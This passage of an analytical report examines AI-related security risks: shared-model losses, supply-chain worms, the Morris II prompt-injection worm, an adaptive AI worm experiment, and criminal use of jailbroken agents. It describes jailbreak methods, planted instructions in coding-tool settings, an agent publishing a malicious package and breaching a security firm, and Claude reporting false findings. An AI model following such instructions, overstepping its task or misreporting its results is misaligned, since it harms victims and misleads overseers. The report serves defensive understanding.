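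Sabotaging roads is also much older than driverless cars. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can remove the stop sign with a spanner, which endangers every driver who doesn't know the junction. Stickers that fool only a model are less dangerous to human drivers, who can still read the sign. But they let an attacker single out machines, and they are less likely to be reported than a missing sign. Sato and colleagues suggest that somebody might do this to damage a company's reputation, since deceiving a LiDAR, unlike throwing rocks, attacks the driving technology itself.

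### Waymo's safety record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). It also calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

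The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It finds that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

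Waymo's human-driver benchmark excludes freeways, where its cars have had more trouble. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company paused freeway service in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed service in July. On November 5, three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

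California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The state found an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. To get the ban lifted, it must prove that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

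These were accidents, with no reported attempt to deceive the cars. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". A car that misreads a real road closure might also misread a fake one.

A driverless car can be easy to deceive and still cause fewer injuries than human drivers, because an attacker must be in the right place with something that works on that particular car, while people drive tired, drunk or distracted every day. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. To cancel that benefit, attackers would have had to cause another 841 injury crashes, or about one for every 320,000 miles driven.

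Waymo's figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they should already include any crash that an attacker secretly caused and that injured someone. However, they cover a period with few known attempts to deceive the cars' sensors, so they can't be used to predict how many people would be hurt if such attempts became common.

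## How one attack reaches many victims

A sticker on a stop sign affects only the cars that pass it, and a malicious email to one AI office assistant exposes only one company's files. Other attacks reach far more people for about the same effort. This can happen because the victims all use the same model or install the same software, or because each infected computer passes the attack on.

### Shared models and correlated losses

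More than a billion people use AI, and a few companies supply most of the models they use. If a bank and a hospital use the same model, an attack prompt that works at the bank has a good chance of working at the hospital. A 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection showed that models from different companies also share weaknesses.

Sharing a model can make the worst case much worse without changing the average loss. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an attack. If their systems are independent, about ten firms lose money in a typical year. Now suppose that all 1,000 rent one model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that attackers find a weakness in it that works against every firm. In most years nobody loses anything, but in a bad year all 1,000 firms do. The average is the same:

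**1,000 firms × 1% × $1 million = 1% × $1 billion = $10 million a year**

With independent systems, the total varies little from year to year. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about three firms, so even in the worst year in a hundred, attackers would hit about 18. An insurer with $20 million in reserve could cover almost any year. The shared weakness would bankrupt that insurer the first time attackers used it, and the chance of that within ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%.

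In practice, an attacker needs time to reach 1,000 firms, and the company that runs the model may notice. The last column of the table assumes that the company blocks the attack after 50 firms have lost money.

| | Independent systems | One shared weakness | Shared, but blocked after 50 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Chance that nobody loses in a given year | almost zero | 99% | 99% |
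| Loss in a bad year (about 1 in 100) | $18 million | $1 billion | $50 million |

A shared model with an alert owner could therefore cut the average loss to a twentieth and still make a bad year almost three times as expensive. The example also assumes that every firm has the same amount to lose. But firms that rent the same model give it different permissions, so an attack that empties one firm's files might only spoil another's summaries.

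Products built on different models can also share a design flaw. Several browsers have an AI assistant that accepts commands from one trusted web page, run by the assistant's developer. The security company Forever Security built a browser extension that could take over this page and issue its own commands. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that the attack worked on products from Google, Perplexity, Microsoft, Opera and Anthropic. In Google's Chrome the extension could switch on the camera, and in Perplexity's Comet it could read any file on the computer. These were demonstrations, and the attack works only if the victim has installed the extension. Each company had to fix its own product. Google fixed Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July.

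### The LiteLLM backdoor

Most programs consist largely of components that other people wrote. Programmers download these components, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Installing one package usually also installs others that it depends on. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something that victims already trust and install.

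LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in a single format. Programmers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Programmers often don't know they are installing it, because it comes with other AI tools that depend on it. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. They had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, and apparently got a key for publishing new versions that way. The malicious versions searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. One version did this as soon as somebody installed it.

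Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) gives the most widely repeated figures, three hours online and nearly 47,000 downloads, which seem to come from two incompatible accounts. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, by the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, counted 46,996 downloads in only 46 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry and removed the files itself, so its figures are probably the best. The download rates differ less than the totals, at about 1,020 a minute for FutureSearch and 780 for PyPI, so the two accounts disagree mainly about how long the malicious versions were available.

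Help Net Security also describes the package as carrying an autonomous attack bot, whereas PyPI, LiteLLM and FutureSearch all describe malware that steals credentials.

The number of downloads does not equal the number of victims, because a company's automated systems may download the same package many times a day, and the malicious code in one of the two versions ran only if the user loaded a particular component. People who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe, because it specified the exact version of each package. But FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version.

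The attack might have lasted longer if the malware had worked properly. FutureSearch reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that a plugin in Cursor, an AI coding tool, had installed LiteLLM automatically. A bug then made the malware start more and more copies of itself until the computer crashed, which led an engineer to investigate.

PyPI recommends that developers set their tools to refuse any version less than three days old. This would have kept out both malicious versions, but it can delay urgent security fixes unless developers make an exception for them. If everybody waited, no early user would notice a crash, so researchers who scan new packages would have to find the malware within those three days.

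The attack did not depend on an AI system misbehaving. Criminals had already used the same method against ordinary packages. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign hit several other targets before LiteLLM, and telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days after it. AI mattered mainly because it had made LiteLLM popular. Programs that use LiteLLM also tend to hold keys to paid AI services, which are worth stealing.

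### Worms that spread through developers

Attackers who steal a developer's keys may be able to tamper with the packages that developer publishes. The people who install those packages may be developers too, and their keys can then be stolen in turn. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, can repeat this cycle without an attacker directing each step.

On May 11, 2026, attackers spreading the Mini Shai-Hulud worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026). One of these packages normally has more than 12 million downloads a week. SC Media (2026) reports that the whole wave of attacks affected more than 170 packages with over 518 million downloads, though the download total appears to measure the packages' popularity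 rather than how many people installed the malicious versions.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how the worm reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates or taken customer data, but it replaced the certificates as a precaution, so everyone with its Mac apps had to update. OpenAI had already begun adding a setting to its computers that delays new packages, but those two devices did not have it yet.

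TeamPCP, the group behind the worm, published its code in mid-May, and a variant called Miasma appeared within weeks. Microsoft (2026) found Miasma in more than 90 versions of 32 packages from Red Hat, a large supplier of business software. The attackers had entered through one GitHub account. Tenable traces the campaign to a developer's credential that criminals had stolen seven weeks earlier.

Red Hat's publishing process attached a digital signature to each package to show that it was authentic. The worm published through the same process, so its malicious versions carried valid signatures. JFrog (2026) points out that a signature can show where a package was built but not whether an attacker controlled that place. The attack's wide reach did not lead to great damage. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says customers don't need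 to do anything. The company did not release the web console that uses these packages while the malicious versions were available, and its release process would have removed the part of each package that runs on installation.

Seventy-three of Microsoft's code repositories disappeared from GitHub on June 5. The Hacker News (2026) describes all 73 as victims of Miasma, which probably overstates the infection. An early report by OpenSourceMalware treated the link to Miasma as unconfirmed. According to Techzine, Microsoft deliberately took the repositories offline while it looked for malicious code, and warned a limited number of customers who might have downloaded some. Microsoft restored the repositories after a review (Expert Insights, *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, 2026).

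At least one repository did contain malicious code that worked in a new way. A project's folder can include settings for the tools that programmers open it with. The attackers added settings for four tools, so that just opening the project could trigger the malware. In the AI coding assistants Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and in the editor VS Code, the settings made the tool run the malware automatically. In Cursor, they contained a written instruction that presented the malware as a required setup step. Only the Cursor version was prompt injection, because it depended on a model following the instruction. The other three misused ordinary automation features, and the one in VS Code needed no AI.

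Tenable found that Mini Shai-Hulud also searched infected computers for the settings of AI coding assistants and rewrote them. This lets the malware return each time the programmer starts the assistant, even after they remove the original package. JFrog found that a later variant contained text meant to override the safeguards of any assistant that read the infected file. It found the text in only four Python packages, so this is evidence that attackers are trying the method, but not that it works well.

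### Malicious add-ons and invented packages

AI agents have their own supply chain of add-ons that connect them to other services or teach them new tasks. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on one called postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email. After 15 harmless versions, its developer added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside address. The add-on's own code did the copying and required no error by the model, so a filter for planted instructions would not have caught it. In February 2026 Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in ClawHub, a public directory for the OpenClaw agent, and found that 341 (12%) were malicious, nearly all from a single campaign. The malicious share of the add-ons that people installed may have been different.

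Models also expose programmers to attack by recommending packages that don't exist. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked whether the packages in them existed. About 5% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with about 22% for models that anyone can download. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for people to install the package. This works better because models often repeat the names they invent. When the researchers repeated a request ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten answers. Programmers who use the same model may therefore receive the same false recommendation. The models in the study are now old, and a current agent can check whether a package exists, but this check doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name.

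An accident in 2026 showed how easily such packages can spread. During a test, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 received setup instructions that referred to a nonexistent package. SC Media reports that the agent then published a malicious package on PyPI, and that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One automated security scanner installed it and exposed credentials, which the agent used to enter a security company's systems.

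### Three earlier worms

Worms caused large-scale damage long before anyone could have built one with AI. The figures for the Morris worm are rough estimates from the time. The Slammer figures come from *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore and colleagues.

| Worm | How it spread | Speed and reach | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Flaws in Unix programs and weak passwords | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet, within about a day | $100,000 to $10 million |
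| Slammer, 2003 | One flaw in Microsoft's database software | At least 75,000 computers, over 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes | Network failures, cancelled flights, cash machines out of service |
| NotPetya, 2017 | An update to Ukrainian accounting software, then a Windows flaw and stolen passwords | Whole corporate networks within hours | Over $10 billion |

The number of computers infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that pace, one infection would grow to 75,000 in a little over two minutes, but the worm produced so much traffic that it slowed its own spread. It carried no code for stealing or destroying anything, so all the damage came from the traffic. NotPetya spread less widely but was much more expensive because it destroyed data. How fast an AI worm spreads and how much damage it does should therefore also be assessed separately.

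Whether a worm takes off depends on its reproduction number *R*, the average number of computers that each infected computer goes on to infect. After *n* rounds, one infection has led to about

**R^n new infections**

If *R* is 1.5, the tenth round produces about 58 new infections. If owners patch half of the vulnerable computers, *R* falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out after an average of four infections in total. Patching one flaw can therefore stop a worm that has no other way in, but owners don't always install the patch in time. Microsoft had published a patch for the Windows flaw months before NotPetya appeared. NotPetya could also use stolen passwords, so it even reached some computers whose owners had installed the patch.

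### A worm made of text

In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed that prompt injection can spread like a worm. Their worm, Morris II, was a passage of text in an email rather than a program, and it spread through AI assistants that read and answer mail.

The assistants in the experiment kept past emails and consulted them when drafting replies. When an assistant retrieved the worm's email, the planted text led the model to do something harmful, such as include the user's personal details in the reply, and to repeat the planted text. The recipient's assistant then stored the text and could later pass it on, without anyone having to click on anything. The researchers demonstrated spam and data theft, and tested the approach with Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the freely available LLaVA.

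They built the assistants themselves and attacked no real users, so the experiment showed that the mechanism works but not how far it would travel. That depends on how many recipients have a vulnerable assistant. Suppose an infected assistant writes to 20 people before its owner notices, 30% of them use an assistant of the same kind, and the planted text works on half of those:

**R = 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3**

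The worm would spread quickly. If a better model reduced the success rate from 50% to 2%, *R* would fall to 0.12 and the worm would die out almost at once. A success rate can therefore be low enough to stop a worm even if it is still too high to protect a company from repeated attacks. Requiring a person to approve each reply would also reduce *R*, if they noticed the extra text.

A later version of the paper added a filter for replies that repeat too much of the incoming text. It caught every worm in the researchers' tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Attackers who knew about the filter might do better, as they did against most of the filters Nasr and colleagues tested.

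### A worm that plans its own attacks

Morris II spreads only between AI assistants. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an AI agent to break into computers whether or not they run any AI. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, but this one uses a language model to examine each computer for a weakness and devise an attack to suit it. If the attack fails, the model tries something else.

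The researchers used an unmodified 2025 model that anyone can download and run on a single powerful graphics processor (GPU). When the worm took over a computer with a suitable GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to the stronger ones. The attacker therefore paid nothing for the extra computing power and did not depend on an AI company that could close an account.

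The test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included Linux and Windows servers and small connected devices. Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human help after the start. These were the averages:

| Stage | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines on which the worm gained administrator control | 23.1 of 33 (70%) |
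| Machines on which it started a working copy of itself | 20.4 of 33 (62%) |

In some runs the worm reached a seventh generation, a copy seven steps from the original. It also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. Such warnings have always helped attackers as well as defenders, but turning one into a working attack used to take skilled labour. A worm that can do this within days leaves system owners less time to install a patch.

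The 70% figure is weak evidence of how the worm would do in a real company. The researchers planted at least one exploitable flaw in every machine and installed no software to detect or block attacks. On a real network, the worm would have to find vulnerable machines among well-protected ones, and its failed attempts might alert somebody. In the experiment, the worm also began with access to a machine inside the network and to GPUs outside it. Many small firms have no suitable GPU, so blocking connections to unfamiliar outside servers might cut most infected machines off from the model.

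The worm was also slow, taking up to a week to infect about 20 machines, whereas Slammer infected tens of thousands in minutes. The small network makes this comparison unfair, but a worm that has to reason about each target will probably always be slower than one that repeats a single attack. Slowness gives defenders more time, unless the worm is also hard to notice. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no means of hiding, so the experiment can't show how long a stealthier version would last. They also left parts of the design unpublished and kept the worm in an isolated network. They had to enforce that isolation from outside the infected machines, because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code when an attack failed.

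### How much of this is new

Dan Geer and colleagues warned in 2003 that the dominance of Windows let one flaw affect most of the world's computers. Organizations that rent the same few AI models create a similar dependence. NotPetya combined a supply-chain attack with a worm before Mini Shai-Hulud did, and Mini Shai-Hulud would have spread through npm even if nobody used coding assistants. The best-documented mass attacks of 2026 mostly show that AI developers rely on the same vulnerable supply chain as everyone else, and that AI tools give malware more places to hide and more keys to steal. They are therefore poor evidence that AI systems are unusually fragile.

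The two laboratory worms differ more from past attacks. Slammer could infect only computers with one particular program, but a passage of plain English may work on assistants from several companies, whatever software surrounds them. The worm that Guan and colleagues built can also switch to another weakness after an owner patches the first. If a computer has three exploitable flaws, patching the one that a fixed attack relies on will stop that attack, but an adaptive worm might use any of the three, so the owner has to fix them all.

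Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm removes a trade-off that used to protect many potential victims. Skilled attackers could tailor an attack to one target, but this took so much work that they concentrated on valuable ones. Earlier worms spread widely with little effort, but their fixed attacks worked only on computers with matching weaknesses. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues made much the same argument about spear phishing. The worm experiment supports the argument for computers with known kinds of weakness, but not yet for well-defended networks. It also does not show that attackers would choose such a worm over easier methods, which already gave them access to software packages with millions of users.

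### Correcting every copy at once

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can protect all its customers at once by adding a filter, restricting a tool or replacing the model. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers, without customers having to act. With NotPetya, by contrast, a patch had been available for months, but each organisation had to install it. A developer with many customers may also spot an attack sooner, because it can compare suspicious requests from different firms. It can close the accounts of people who use its model to attack others.

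These advantages could outweigh the danger of sharing a model, as in the example where the owner blocks an attack after it has hit 50 firms. But the owner first has to notice the attack, and a central repair can't recover stolen data. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions for everyone, but the stolen keys still worked until each victim replaced them. Similarly, malicious code returned to a Microsoft project in June through a contributor's account that the attackers had already misused in May, possibly because nobody had fully replaced the account's credentials.

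Central control is also a risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was an accident, but an attacker who gained control of an AI company's servers could likewise reach every customer through the system the company uses to deliver fixes.

This central protection doesn't cover models that people download and run themselves. Their developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and usually can't tell who is using the old one. A firm that runs a downloaded model in its office assistant therefore depends on its own updates for safety, as firms did before NotPetya. Some downloadable models were also among the easiest to hijack in Gray Swan's December 2026 comparison.

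Attackers who run a downloaded model have no reason to update it, and they can remove its safeguards. Guan and colleagues conclude that a developer's refusals and usage limits don't affect a worm that carries its own model. Shutting down one infected machine would not stop the worm either, because copies on other machines keep running and can infect that machine again after its owner has cleaned it. The researchers instead recommend dividing networks into isolated parts, so that an infected machine can't reach most of the others, and adapting the worm's methods to find and patch weaknesses before an attacker does.

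## What attackers gain by using AI themselves

The worm that Guan and colleagues built could break into computers that ran no AI, because the attacker was the one using AI. Criminals could already buy much of the help that AI gives them. They could rent an exploit kit, which tries a fixed list of known software flaws on everyone who visits a web page. They could also send one scam to a million addresses, or hire a specialist for work they couldn't do themselves. AI adds to the potential for harm only as far as it improves on these options.

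### Cost, speed and skill

A criminal who wants money has a reason to attack when

**chance of success × gain > cost of the attack**

Suppose a hired specialist charges $5,000 to try to break into a firm and succeeds one time in ten. The attack is profitable on average only if a success brings in more than $50,000. If an AI agent makes the attempt for $50 and succeeds one time in twenty, the threshold falls to $1,000. These figures are invented, but they show how a cheaper attack can endanger more people even if it succeeds less often, since almost any small business has $1,000 to lose.

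In spring 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and got into its database. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes how he used a Google AI agent that types commands, after persuading it to drop its safety warnings. The security company TrendAI calculated that the AI wrote 89% of the text in the logs, including all the code, and he wrote the rest. This figure doesn't measure whether he could have done the work alone.

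Older attack programs were already fast, but they failed when something unexpected happened. When firewalls began to block this criminal's connections to the clinic, he had the agent read a two-page description of his setup and move everything to a new server. The agent fixed several errors without his help and finished the first move in six minutes.

Speed also matters when a software company publishes a patch. Attackers have long compared a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attacked people who hadn't installed the patch. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google found in November 2026 that AI agents can now compare the versions, write the exploit (the code that takes advantage of the flaw) and test it. Companies are much slower, and TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that organisations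 in the US telecoms company's latest yearly study of data breaches took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to exploit, up from 32 the year before.

AI also lets attackers respond faster to defenders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rewrote it until they no longer did. Previously, attackers needed days of skilled work to get around each new detection rule. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* explains that AI attack systems currently leave many traces that defenders can recognise.

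The evidence on whether AI makes up for a lack of skill is more mixed. Exploit kits and ready-made scripts let people with little knowledge attack computers that had certain flaws. A model can also explain an unfamiliar system and write code for it. Security professionals quoted in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* expect novices to gain most because they start with no skills. But the article also cites two groups, Lapsus$ and Killnet, whose young or less knowledgeable members succeeded with simple methods. It adds that attacking industrial machinery requires detailed knowledge of the particular site, which a model may not have.

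### Messages tailored to each victim

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could take over the slow work of spear phishing. Their software searched the web for information about each of its targets and wrote an email to match. They divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked on the link:

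| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person's help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54% figures is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The experiment therefore shows that AI-tailored emails work much better than generic ones, but not that AI is exactly as good as an expert. Rough equality would be enough for a criminal, because the software can repeat the work for thousands of people.

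Much larger tests have produced much lower click rates. Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, sent simulated attacks to about 53,000 people in 2023. Emails written by its human experts fooled 4.2% of recipients, and emails written by ChatGPT fooled 2.9%. By March 2025, Hoxhunt's AI agent was fooling more people than its experts were, 2.78% against 2.25%. Hoxhunt profits from concern about phishing, but it also published the 2023 result, in which its experts did better than ChatGPT.

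A relative advantage of 24% is useful, but an attacker may gain more by switching from email to text or voice. In phishing simulations that Verizon studied, text and voice scams on mobile phones had a click rate 40% higher than email scams, according to TechTarget.

In 2025, Heiding and Lermen also worked with the news agency Reuters to test AI-written scam emails on 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked on them. The test included no emails written by people for comparison, so it shows that chatbots can produce scams that work, but not that they work better than human-written ones. In all of these experiments, a click counted as success, but a real thief still has to get a password or a payment from the victim afterwards.

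### What 832 banned accounts show

The largest published study of how attackers use AI comes from Anthropic, a company that sells AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

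Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 account holders, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The median account holder used Claude for 16 techniques. A shorter account, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), adds that the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. This small gap is consistent with AI making up for a lack of skill, but a count of techniques doesn't show how well anyone carried them out.

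Verizon's 2026 study included some of these results. TechTarget gives the study's figure as 15 techniques, with some attackers using 40 or 50, and reports that uncommon techniques made up less than 2.5% of what attackers did with AI.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed and what harm was possible. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They take the increase as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it.

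Better detection could in principle explain the entire rise. Suppose the service always has 500 low-risk attackers and 500 higher-risk ones. In the first six months, the company bans 20% of the low-risk group and 10% of the higher-risk group. That is 100 accounts and 50 accounts, so a third of those banned are higher risk. If the company then learns to catch 25% of the higher-risk group, it bans 125 of them along with the same 100 low-risk users. The higher-risk share of bans rises to 56%, although the attackers have not changed.

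One clear case in a sample of caught users is enough to prove that people use AI for a certain purpose. But the sample can't show how common that use is among all attackers, because it leaves out those who escaped notice and those who ran a downloaded model on their own computers. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts for which they had enough detail, which may favour long and ambitious operations. Nobody knows what the same 832 people would have done without AI, and a man who used Claude to write malware might have bought some instead.

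### Three operations and the people behind them

Detailed investigations of single operations say more about how much work attackers can hand over.

| Operation | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, disclosed November 2025 | Found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords, sorted stolen data | Chose targets, approved each major step, checked results |
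| Mass credential theft, reported September 2026 | Planned, built and ran a system that scanned for flaws and collected logins | Wrote the prompt and the agents' instructions |
| Operation Snowball, reported November 2026 | Broke in, changed its methods when blocked, collected data | Configured the agent, chose the network, sent brief messages |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its members told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Some security experts doubt that figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

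Even if that estimate is right, it only measures share of the labour. The group got into only a handful of its targets, mostly with ordinary open-source tools. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check what it found.

In one example of an attack using AI, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. If a two-hour task needs six minutes of attention, one person can supervise 20 such tasks at once. This matters more to a small gang, which probably couldn't have hired 20 specialists, than to an intelligence service, which could.

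Google's investigators found the second operation after an attacker compromised an organisation's cloud computing account. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from other organisations and people in less than six hours. The AI agents fixed their own errors and kept changing their internet addresses. Because they worked from the victim's cloud account, their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate business. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* notes that a person still wrote the prompt and instructions that started the campaign.

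In Operation Snowball, an AI agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms company and 13 organisations that used its data centre. The security group Malbear Labs found over 70 transcripts in a folder the agent's operator had left open to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*. The agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash. Its jailbreak prompt, roughly 78,000 characters long, described refusing a request as a malfunction, and the transcripts record no refusals. The operator chose part of the network to attack, put three computers off limits and otherwise sent messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, it wrote a replacement.

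The agent's instructions also set up a points system for the attack. Romania's Știrile ProTV reports that the agent could earn up to 50 points for a server and 2,000 for getting into the security platform, and that it had 3,725 points when Malbear found it. The agent reported access to millions of patient records, but it is unclear from Malbear's account whether anyone confirmed this with the victims, or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations. Claude's false reports in the espionage campaign are a good reason to treat this agent's claims with caution.

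People did less of the work in Snowball than in the espionage campaign, but these cases can't establish a trend because different investigators chose them for being unusual. Google said in September that it had not yet seen criminals or spies use a fully autonomous system against real targets. A month earlier, Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report of such an attack, in which eight agents spent four days inside a government network with minimal human oversight. The disagreement may be over how little a person has to do before an attack counts as fully autonomous. By November, Google expected sophisticated attacks of this kind within three to six months.

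### Old techniques and new flaws

Sceptics can cite these cases as evidence that AI mostly helps attackers use familiar methods. Snowball's agent got into two systems through flaws made public in 2013 and 2020, and into the patient database because the database still had its default login. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, told Hindustan Times that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", with much greater speed and scale. Verizon's figure of under 2.5% for unusual techniques also supports this argument.

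That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a technique is a broad category. Breaking in through a flaw in a public website counts as a common technique even if nobody knew about the flaw before. The catalogue also has no entry for an AI agent that runs several stages of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 of their observations to existing categories, yet they consider this kind of coordination the main difference between the most dangerous attackers and the rest.

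A better test is whether attackers have used AI to find zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers don't yet know about. Before AI, criminals generally had to find these themselves or buy them from specialists.

In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. A criminal group used AI to find a flaw in a popular system administration tool and write an exploit that bypassed the tool's two-factor login, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*. The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a type of error that older automated tools tend to miss. Google believes it may have prevented a large-scale attack by discovering the exploit.

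Anthropic describes two more cases. In one, a group in China that included two undergraduates had Claude search the software of network equipment for flaws around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in a security product in its own laboratory. In the other, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites with it.

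AI has already helped attackers exploit previously undocumented flaws, which rules out the strict sceptical view that AI-assisted attacks only reuse old methods. The milder view, that most of them do, still fits the evidence. But it isn't very reassuring, because expected harm also rises when criminals make more attempts with old methods.

### Stolen access

Advanced models cost money, and their developers watch for misuse. Google's researchers call the price of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, Help Net Security reports. Attackers can avoid paying by stealing API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves to a paid AI service.

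According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, or hide behind the owner's name. People linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the activist who attacked WordPress sites used only stolen keys for a month. Another group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but it connected customers to a different model and its software stole their logins.

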